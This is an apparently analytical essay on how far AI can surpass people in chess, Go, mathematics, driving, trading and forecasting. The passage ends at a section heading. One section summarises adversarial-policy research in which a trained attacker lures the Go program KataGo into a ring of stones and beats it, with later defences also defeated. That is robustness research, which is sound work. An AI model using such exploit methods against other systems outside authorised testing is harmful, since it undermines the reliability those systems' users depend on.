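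Top chess programs draw most of their games with one another. Schröder (2026), in *Diary STC rating list*, ran a January version of Stockfish through 27,000 fast games against other strong programs. It won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358, for a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 rating points. Programs ranked fifth to tenth in Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026) drew between 61% and 67% of their games. With more time, almost all games are drawn. In correspondence chess, where players have days for a move and may consult programs, a commenter in *ELO rating* pointed to a championship in which the only wins occurred because a participant had died. This suggests that the best programs are close to perfect play from the normal starting position, although programs that share a blind spot would also draw with one another.

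Estimates of the rating of perfect chess play differ widely. Friedel, in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, expects that no player or program will ever go much beyond 4,000. Extending the trend in draw rates until every game is drawn gives about 5,200, and one loose upper bound is above 10,000. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, treats this as a more mundane question about the resolution limit of the measuring tools. That seems right, since the estimates differ mainly in how they extend the scale beyond the players it was built to compare.

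### Starting a piece down

Handicap games measure the machines' lead in chess material. The stronger side starts without a piece, and the handicap that makes the match even shows how much material its extra skill is worth. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that a knight handicap is worth about 3 times as much as a handicap of a particular pawn, a rook about 4 times and a queen about 8 times. Volunteers have trained versions of Leela, a neural-network chess program, for these games, and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers.

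| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time per player | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Club players to international masters | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
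| Queen, with the opponent giving up a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet | Drew the match |

Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura, one of the world's strongest fast-chess players, was surprised to lose the rook match. Nakamura also had the first move in eight of the 14 games. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 of the queen-for-knight games described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the speeds he allowed. Only Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 at blitz, succeeded, and he had a losing record on his first day.

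These results depend heavily on thinking time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports an earlier match against the grandmaster Awonder Liang, in which Leela started without a knight. Liang lost six games and drew four at three minutes plus two seconds a move, but won one and drew three of the rest. Benjamin then played eight games at classical speed, also with an extra knight. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes a message that he led 4–3 before the last game, so he could no longer lose the match. From games in which Leela started without a rook, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that people play about 600 Elo points better at classical speed than at blitz. At classical speed, Leela without a rook would be fairly matched against an international master rated around 2400, and Leela without a knight against a strong grandmaster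 rated around 2600.

Some years ago, Steve Newman argued in Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* that a computer could not beat the human champion if it gave up a queen. He took this as a sign that the machines' lead in chess was large but not overwhelming. His claim still holds at blitz and slower speeds, since a player near international master level can break even in blitz with an extra queen, and the champion is rated several hundred points higher. At bullet speed, roughly a minute per game, Nakamura's drawn match puts the claim in doubt. The lead is still larger than many players would have guessed, because losing a rook is normally more than enough to make a master resign.

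Handicap games also show that a player who knows the objectively best move can still get better at beating fallible opponents. For a player who starts a queen down, every move loses against a perfect opponent, so theory alone gives no reason to prefer one move to another. Leela does well because it picks moves that leave people with difficult problems. In Jerusalem, no one who started a rook up beat it with less than 97% accuracy, as judged by another program, and some players lost with 90–92%.

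### A hole in superhuman Go

Go programs passed people later than chess programs did, but just as decisively. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that a successor trained only by playing against itself beat the 2016 version 100–0. If human masters are three or four handicap stones short of perfect play, as has been estimated, the room above them is smaller than those scores might suggest.

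People then found a serious weakness in these programs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its main trick is to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surround it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, a mistake most human players would notice. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tried three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

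The attacking program is otherwise poor at Go. Amateurs beat it easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. A single rating for each player cannot represent this circle. KataGo does outplay people in ordinary games, but its average performance in those games is a poor guide to the worst case, when an opponent has had time to look for a flaw.

### Problems that people had left open

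In 2026 AI solved several mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Because no person had solved them, each correct solution proves that there was room above what people had achieved.

Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, for points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May. By July, a 1.2-million-line version of the disproof had appeared in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step.

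The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in the same month. It concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another. If a map's Jacobian determinant is constant and not zero, the map never sends two nearby points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map never does so for distant points either. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks a map in three dimensions that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced. Alpöge credited another mathematician with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point. Checking those three values takes only arithmetic with fractions. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

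In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), the outside experts who accepted the proof, wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the proof had not properly credited the earlier human work it relied on.

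The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of code. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib organisations, which maintain the checking software and its main library, endorsed the proof the next day.

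These results rule out a ceiling on mathematics at the level people had reached by 2025. They are weaker evidence of how high the ceiling is, because a problem can stay open for lack of attention rather than lack of ability. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that an expert might have found any one of the improvements in a few months. Even on famous problems, people were sometimes close. Hours before OpenAI announced in September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, Tristan Buckmaster posted about his own progress with Alpöge. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes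 that their work built on a programme begun by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

Generations of mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so neglect cannot explain why it remained unproved for so long. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says it was the problem people had most often named in advance, whereas one could reasonably wonder whether earlier successes were famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. He adds that forecasters had badly misjudged how far away a solution was, since a week earlier they still expected one around 2035.

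### Better ideas or more work?

An AI could solve an open problem by having better ideas than people, or by trying more things, working faster and remembering more of the literature. The difference matters for estimating how far AI could surpass people, because more computing power directly lets an AI try more things and work faster, but nobody knows how good its ideas could become.

In one well-documented case, Anthropic reported in August that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. Under the hypothesis, the zeta function's nontrivial zeros, which are the points where it equals zero that matter for the primes, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. In a first session it produced 650 ideas, all of which failed. In a second it coordinated about 60 copies of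 itself, wrote hundreds of small programs and downloaded 54 papers. Few mathematicians would have time to try 650 failed ideas on one problem. But search alone does not explain the result, because a person who tried that many bad ideas would usually have nothing to show for it either.

Speed is easiest to see in proof checking. An OpenAI model, steered by a mathematician, wrote the 1.2 million lines for the unit distance problem in three weeks. Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, has 2.3 million lines and took its contributors nine years. The model therefore wrote about eighty times as fast, although some of its code was horrible. The same proof also illustrates recall, because a question about points in a plane turned out to need hard theorems from class field theory, a branch of number theory that a geometer might never have studied.

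The Jacobian map is better evidence of ideas, as opposed to blind search. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Terence Tao thought a brute-force search highly unlikely to find such a map. By his count, a general polynomial of the map's degree in three variables has 120 coefficients, while making the determinant constant requires about 1,300 of the determinant's coefficients to vanish. The map works for a geometric reason, based on the three ways of splitting a cubic polynomial into a linear and a quadratic factor, but people worked that out after they had seen the map. Somebody could have used this structure to find the map, but how much of it Fable understood remains an open question.

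Alpöge has described how he and Claude worked on the Riemann proof. He says he planned to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and steered the work to the right analogous situation, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He was most impressed by Claude's suggestion to repeat a standard construction, known as a theta lift, √X times when dealing with numbers up to X. He also calls the amount of mathematics in the argument astounding, so wide recall mattered too. His account begins with a result that OpenAI had released on 6 October and ends on 16 November, less than six weeks later. It is one person's account, and he works for the company that makes Claude, but he had little reason to play down his own part.

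A firmer separation would need figures that companies rarely publish. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing power used. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. That is impressive however many other problems the company tried, but nobody can work out a success rate without knowing that number.

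Tao's example of a controlled test is First Proof. Mathematicians contribute ten research problems that they have solved but never posted online, and experts grade the AI systems' answers. In the second batch, at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable solution to seven of the ten, using tens to hundreds of dollars of computing per problem. The test removes the reporting bias, but because a person has already solved every problem, even a perfect score would only match what the contributors had done between them. The cost and speed might still be superhuman, and so might the breadth, since no single contributor works in all ten fields.

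### When people already score 100%

First Proof is an example of a test ceiling: no machine can outscore people who can already answer every question.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, a result that ARC Prize verified and Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The model at least matched people on this test, but a perfect score can't show whether it surpassed them or by how much.

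The perfect score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. A score therefore measures a model together with the software around it, and a low score may reflect the software more than the model. Test designers can raise a test's ceiling by adding puzzles no person can solve, or by scoring players on how many moves or how much time they need, with no upper limit on the score. Placing many tests on a common scale also helps, but only if some are hard enough to separate the best performers.

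### Where answers can be checked

Chess, Go and mathematical proof all have clear rules and results that a computer can check, which may be partly why machines' known leads over people are large. Researchers need a way to score answers to measure a lead, and developers use the same kind of scoring to train their systems. For both reasons, checkable tasks are a biased sample of what people do. Driving is messier, but crash records allow some measurement. For a task such as founding a company, there is no agreed score for the best human performance, let alone the best possible performance.

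Newman observed that computers had a huge lead over people in multiplication, a smaller one in chess and none in writing novels or large programs. He proposed a different explanation for this pattern, that the lead might shrink as tasks become more complex and open-ended, and he left open whether this was temporary. Later results are evidence against complexity being the main obstacle. The Riemann proof is as complex as almost anything people have attempted. Genewein and colleagues cite a project that used AI to translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Both tasks are very complex, but a computer can check a proof completely and test much of a program's behaviour.

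Within mathematics, too, some qualities of a solution are easier to check than others. Tao lists several things mathematicians want from a solution besides correctness, including that others can understand it and build on it. He finds that AI-written proofs are well formatted but tend to dwell on trivial steps and rush the interesting ones. The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that an attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge himself called slop. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A computer could check all 17 million lines of the proof, but it has no comparable way to check whether an explanation would help mathematicians understand the result.

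## Why might greater intelligence pay more in trading than in driving?

AI systems already drive cars and trade financial assets without a person making each decision, but the benefit of doing better differs greatly between the two tasks. In driving, it seems to level off not far above the performance of a good human driver, whereas a trader who becomes slightly better than their rivals can make a fortune, at least until the rivals respond.

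### Where Grace expects headroom

Grace lists several kinds of task that seem to leave little room above human performance. In some, people know what the best performance looks like and can already get close to it. A practised person solves a Rubik's cube almost every time, so no machine can be much more reliable. In others, people already get most of the value. Grace suggests that forks are 95% as good as they can be, since most of a fork's value comes from having a handle with prongs on the end. If so, even a much smarter designer could add little. Other tasks, such as weather forecasting, become intractable soon after the human level, so complexity can limit headroom as well as simplicity.

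Grace expects more room above human performance where doing a task twice as fast is twice as good and thinking takes up most of the time. She also expects it where theory suggests that the best possible performance is far beyond anything yet achieved, and where people use poor methods. People often handle one kind of problem with ways of thinking suited to another. When Grace thinks about macroeconomics, for example, she seems to rely mostly on her intuitions about water.

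Contests also leave a lot of room for greater intelligence to help, because performance matters only relative to an opponent's. Extra skill stays valuable as long as the opponent keeps improving too, but it may create nothing new. If both sides in a trial hire superhuman lawyers, the verdict may be the same as if neither had.

Driving belongs partly on both lists. The best possible safety record is obviously zero crashes, and people's record is already fairly good. But their method is poor, since they depend on one pair of eyes and a brain that gets tired and distracted. Crash records give some idea of how much safer a machine can be without those weaknesses.

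### Driving after an 82% cut in injury crashes

In the cities where Waymo runs its robotaxis, human drivers are in about 3.77 injury-causing crashes per million miles, or roughly one every twenty years for someone who drives 13,000 miles a year. Waymo reports that its own cars were in 0.67 such crashes per million miles, 82% fewer, over 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars were in about 182 crashes, 841 fewer than the 1,023 or so that human drivers would have been in.

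Even a perfectly intelligent driver could have prevented at most the remaining 182 crashes, which is 22% of the number Waymo has already prevented. Reaching zero is probably impossible while people share the road. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. Waymo counts crashes whoever is at fault, and a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

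The same record looks less like a plateau when measured by the distance between crashes. People drive about 265,000 miles per injury crash, and Waymo's cars drive about 1.5 million. A tenfold improvement would raise Waymo's figure to 15 million, a much larger gain in miles than the one it has already made over human drivers. But that improvement would prevent only 0.6 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.1 for the gain already made. Waymo recommends counting crashes per mile partly for this reason in the notes on its method.

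The 82% figure depends on a fair comparison with human drivers, which is hard to make. Waymo counts its own crashes using reports that federal rules require it to file. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raises the human figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction the reduction would be about 74%, so the correction accounts for only a small part of the 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries, which were 95% lower.

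A more important limit is that the human figures cover everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The 82% therefore overstates how much safer Waymo's cars are than a careful, sober driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) tests the system against a stricter standard, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. But nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, so we can't calculate their crash rate and compare it with Waymo's. The 82% comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from older miles may not reflect the present fleet.

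An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety came to a similar overall figure. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

The two analyses differ on San Francisco. The institute found that all reportable crashes fell by only 35% there, its smallest clear improvement, while Waymo's figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes, its largest. The analyses count different crashes, and Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix. The results for single cities therefore seem to depend heavily on method, unlike the overall reduction in injury crashes.

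It is harder to tell whether Waymo's cars are still getting safer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 7.1 million Waymo miles that had already found an 80% reduction in injury crashes. Since then, the service has spread to new cities and the method has changed, so the earlier and later figures are not directly comparable, but they are consistent with safety gains that level off.

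### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua reports that three of them had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame six days earlier, and that in San Francisco another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It had paused them in May after similar incidents and gradually resumed them from late July. The company said the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

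Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* attributes the first suspension to 13 construction-zone incidents, after which Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars to fix their software. According to the federal regulator's explanation in The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026), the software missed the closure signs in some situations and prioritized avoiding other road hazards in others.

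None of this affects the 82% figure, because the human benchmark leaves out freeways and because driving into a closed lane counts as a crash only if the car hits something. An average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence about situations that rarely come up. The Go program KataGo had the same kind of weakness, a blind spot for rings of stones.

These incidents are good evidence that driving is still hard for machines, but they do not show that there is much room above human skill. Nearly every licensed driver understands a row of cones across a lane, so a machine that learns to handle them perfectly only matches people. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, and in 2020 the public could first ride without a driver in Phoenix. Machines needed eleven years of expensive engineering to do in one city what many teenagers learn in a few months. Tying shoelaces is a more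 extreme case. It is hard for a robot, but a robot that did it perfectly would have no advantage over most eight-year-olds.

### What a small edge is worth

A trader makes money by judging a price better than whoever is on the other side of the trade. Even slightly better judgement can be worth a lot, as a simple betting game shows.

Suppose a bettor can stake money at even odds again and again, so that each win pays as much as the stake and each loss forfeits it. If the bettor wins with probability p and stakes a fraction f of their wealth every time, the average growth rate per bet is

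g = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what fraction of their wealth a bettor should stake to make it grow fastest. At even odds, that fraction is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning. This is also the bettor's edge, or average profit per dollar staked. With a 51% chance of winning, the edge is two cents per dollar and the best stake is 2% of wealth. With a 55% chance, both are five times as large. Wealth then grows about 25 times as fast, because the bettor stakes five times as much and makes five times the profit on each dollar.

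| Chance of winning | Best stake | Growth per bet | $10,000 after 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nothing | 0 | $10,000 |
| 51% | 2% of wealth | 0.02% | $12,200 |
| 53% | 6% of wealth | 0.18% | $60,600 |
| 55% | 10% of wealth | 0.50% | $1.5 million |

The final column assumes that the bettor wins exactly the expected share of bets. Winning four more bets in every hundred turns a gain of about a fifth into a 150-fold gain. In driving, improving from Waymo's record to perfection would increase the number of crashes prevented by at most 22%.

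Trading quickly and often can make up for weaker judgement. A bettor who wins 51% of the time but places 25 times as many independent bets gets rich as quickly as one who wins 55%. But overconfidence is very expensive. Someone who wins 51% of bets but stakes 10% of their wealth each time, as if they won 55%, will typically have about 5% of their money left after 1,000 bets. A trader therefore needs both good judgement and an accurate sense of how good it is.

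### Why the fortune stops growing

At 55%, the bettor in the table would have about $220 million after 2,000 bets and $34 billion after 3,000. The next stake would then be more than $3 billion, but people would have stopped accepting the bets long before that.

In a real market the limit comes sooner, because buying a stock pushes up its price. Suppose a stock trades at $10, a trader knows it is worth $12, and every thousand shares the trader buys raise the price by one cent. After 200,000 shares the price reaches $12, and there is no more profit in buying. The trader has made about $200,000, and could not have made more from that stock with a thousand times as much money. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, estimates this cost with a common rule, which multiplies the stock's daily volatility by the square root of the order's share of daily trading. If the stock moves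 2% on a typical day, an order for 1% of the day's trading costs an extra 0.2%, which is enough to cancel many small advantages.

Rivals also act on the same information. Wang tested a rule that bought a stock for one day after a headline about good results and bet against it after a headline about bad ones. The rule made 0.32% per trade in a careless simulation that let it trade at the day's closing price on news that came out that evening. It lost 0.07% per trade when it had to wait for the next morning's opening price, because other people had already moved the price. Across the 2026 headlines, Wang found no measurable profit left one hour after publication.

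A profitable strategy also tends to become less profitable as it is used. Competitors who figure it out will copy it, and people who keep losing to it may stop trading. Even the most successful traders run into limits of scale. Renaissance Technologies, whose Medallion fund has one of the best records in investing history, closed the fund to outsiders and regularly pays out the profits instead of letting the fund grow.

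A more intelligent trader could look for more mispriced stocks instead of buying more of the same one. Thousands of copies of an AI could study every small company that no human analyst follows, and might find many pricing errors that nobody had noticed. This would raise the limit on the AI's profits but not remove it, since its own trades would correct those prices too.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in 1980 why markets never quite run out of pricing errors. If prices already reflected everything that anybody could find out, research would earn nothing, so nobody would pay for it. But without research, prices could not reflect what research would uncover. Prices must therefore stay wrong by just enough to repay the cost of finding the errors. In their model, random changes in the supply of an asset also affect its price, so people who do no research can't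 learn from the price everything that informed traders know.

A better AI can make one trader richer, but if every trader has it, traders as a group might end up no richer than before. If pricing errors are worth $50 million a year, research costs each firm $1 million a year, and the firms share the profits equally, new firms will enter until there are about fifty, when each barely covers its costs. If one of them then gets an AI that does the same research for $10,000, it saves almost all of the $1 million, and it gains more if the AI finds errors that the others miss. If every firm gets the AI, more firms enter and trade the errors away until the remaining profit again barely covers the cost of research, which is now much lower.

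### Do more intelligent investors earn more?

The best-known evidence comes from Finland, where nearly every man of draft age takes an intelligence test. *Do Smart Investors Outperform Dumb Investors?* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2009) combined two decades of these scores with records of stock trades. It controlled for wealth, age, how often people traded and the main factors known to affect stock returns, and reports that the stocks high-IQ investors bought earned up to 11% more per year than the stocks below-average-IQ investors bought. High-IQ investors also got better prices when they bought and sold.

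The published version, *IQ, trading behavior, and performance* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2012), describes some of the habits behind this. High-IQ investors were less prone to the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. They were also more active in selling at a loss to reduce their tax, and better at choosing when to buy. *IQ and Mutual Fund Choice* (Grinblatt, Ikäheimo and colleagues, 2012) found that high-IQ men avoided the types of fund that tend to charge high fees, and preferred the cheapest funds within each type.

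This is good evidence that intelligence pays in the market, at least within the human range, but "up to 11%" is the largest gap found and concerns purchases, not whole portfolios. Part of the advantage comes from avoiding mistakes such as paying high fees, which anyone can do by buying a cheap fund that tracks the whole market. That part stops growing once the mistakes are gone. The advantage from picking stocks well could keep growing, because it depends on being better than other people. We can't tell from the Finnish data how much, since they compare private investors with one another and include nobody much more intelligent than the best professional traders.

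### How AI traders have done

Most public tests of AI traders have found no edge. In the Alpha Arena contest of autumn 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four lost between 42% and 59% of their money. Together, the six lost about 30%. The contest lasted just over two weeks (Protos, *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*), which is far too short to tell skill from luck.

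*Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a live contest in which language models traded US stocks with simulated money. Models that knew finance well still often missed important events or reasoned badly about them, so being able to explain finance did not guarantee a profit.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger record, from two systems. In one, 3,505 accounts traded real cryptocurrency for three weeks in early 2026, and only 16% finished in profit. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, which would have made most strategies lose money. In the other system, where fees were much lower and most of the money was simulated, agents made a profit on 41% of their trades over four days in August, compared with 50% for ordinary human traders on the same exchange. The agents also chose their stakes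 badly. They typically took positions worth five times the money they had put up, whether the market was calm or volatile. By Kelly's reasoning, they should have staked less when the risk was greater, and nothing when they had no edge.

Barton and colleagues also gave three leading models the same 416 situations from their trading records and found no measurable difference in the quality of the decisions. Claude Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run on them as Qwen3.7-plus. This comparison comes closest to directly testing whether a more capable model trades better, but it covers only short-term cryptocurrency trades, where there may have been little that any model could predict.

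Wang tested six small and mid-sized models on replays of three periods of the US stock market, one of them in 2026. Across 91 runs, no model made a statistically significant profit beyond what it would have earned from the market as a whole and from common investment styles. The models' picks did about as well as random stocks from the same industry. Giving each company another's headlines did not make the results measurably worse. A simple rule that followed price trends made more money than any model in 2020 and 2026. These results are fairly convincing for models of this size, but the strongest models might do better.

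Some results are better. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. However, the account ran on fixed fallback rules instead of a language model's judgement, and its worst fall was larger than the fund's. *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026) mentions a test in which Claude beat human traders 76% of the time. Beating other traders is easier than beating the market, which many of them fail to do.

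Public results may also understate how well AI can trade. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people in finance tend to keep strong findings private. A firm whose AI reliably beat the market would lose money by explaining how, while a researcher whose AI failed has no reason to keep quiet. The published tests are therefore better evidence about ordinary models with ordinary information than about the best trading system.

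### Who gets the benefit

A trader who beats the market does so largely at other people's expense. Before costs, all investors together earn exactly what the market earns, so one can earn more only if others earn less. Trading also benefits society, because more accurate prices help money reach the companies that will use it well, and active traders make it easier for everyone else to buy and sell. But the profit can be far larger than the public benefit. A firm that learns a company's results one second before everybody else might make millions, while the public gets an accurate price only one second sooner.

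In driving, much of the benefit goes to people who have not paid for it, such as pedestrians. By Waymo's figures, its cars have had 87 fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A superhuman driver could therefore save many lives while earning ordinary taxi fares, whereas a superhuman trader could become extremely rich while making the world only slightly better off. In Grace's terms, an AI in a contest can take what people would have won, but no more than was there for them to win. The private gain matters more for what an AI could do with its intelligence, because the winner can spend the money on something else.

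### Is the contrast too neat?

The 22% limit applies only to crashes, and a driving company has other ways to profit. Its software needs no wages, can work all night, and can be copied into every car the company owns. Waymo already provides more than half a million rides a week. Small improvements may also bring large gains. California will keep the freeway ban until the company can show that its cars handle construction zones and emergency vehicles safely, so a small improvement in rare situations could open every freeway in the state. Reimer thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. Robotaxi companies also compete with one another, so being slightly safer or cheaper than a rival could win a lot of business.

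Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If every vehicle crashed at the rate of Waymo's cars on city streets, about two million vehicles a year would still be in injury crashes. The true figure would probably be different, since many of those miles are on freeways or rural roads. Preventing those crashes would be worth a great deal, but most of the commercial gains come from replacing a paid driver. A company gets those gains once its software drives about as well as a person and regulators accept it.

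The objection to expecting a large payoff from intelligence in trading is that prices may be mostly noise. If irreducible error limits even the best possible predictor to winning 51% of its bets, no amount of intelligence will raise that to 55%. A small advantage would also be hard to detect. In Wang's runs, a year of trading typically measured an agent's skill with a standard error of about seven percentage points, so it would take around fifty years to show that a trader with a true advantage of two points a year was not just lucky. The short AI contests therefore cannot rule out a modest edge, and one excellent year is poor evidence of skill.

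Small improvements still have value despite the noise. Raising the bettor's chance of winning from 50.5% to 51% doubles the edge and makes wealth grow four times as fast. A trader who can place thousands of independent bets a day needs only a tiny edge in each, so finding many separate pricing errors may matter more than predicting any one price well.

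## How much room is left in forecasting and persuasion?

Noise limits what even an ideal trader could earn. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that it also limits performance on many other tasks in which people hope or fear that AI will become superhuman. In their view, machines far outplay people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, which few real-world tasks do. Many other tasks, they write, have a high "irreducible error", which nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random, and people are already close to that limit.

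"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and especially if they have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The paper does not define "meaningfully", and it acknowledges that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as overconfidence in forecasting or running out of patience in an argument.

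### The best score a forecaster can get

A common measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

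p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, which doesn't depend on the forecast. Forecasters get the best expected score by saying exactly p, which makes the other term zero. For an event with a true chance of 70%, that score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% can expect 0.25, and someone who says 80% can expect 0.22, which is only 0.01 worse than a superintelligence could expect.

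A gap that small is also hard to detect. On a single question of this kind, luck typically shifts the difference between the two forecasters' scores by about nine times the size of the gap, so telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take more than 300 independent questions. But a small gap in scores can still matter. If a factory has a 1% chance of burning down and a forecaster says 5%, the expected Brier score is only 0.0016 worse than the best possible, yet an insurer who believed the forecast would charge five times the right premium.

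The "true chance" of an event depends on what the forecaster could know. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning given all public information, and a private poll is equally likely to bring good or bad news. The chance rises to 95% if the news is good and falls to 45% if it is bad. Someone who sees the poll can get an expected score of about 0.15, while everyone else can still do no better than 0.21.

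More computation can reduce forecasting error, just as more data can. A person without a computer who is asked whether the millionth digit of π is even can do no better than say 50% and expect a score of 0.25. A laptop can calculate the digit in about a second and score zero. The digit is fixed, but a person can't work it out in time. Some political questions may be partly like this, because the clues are public but scattered through more documents than anyone can read. Some of the error in forecasting them may therefore seem irreducible only because nobody has had time to do the work.

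### How far ahead chaos lets anyone see

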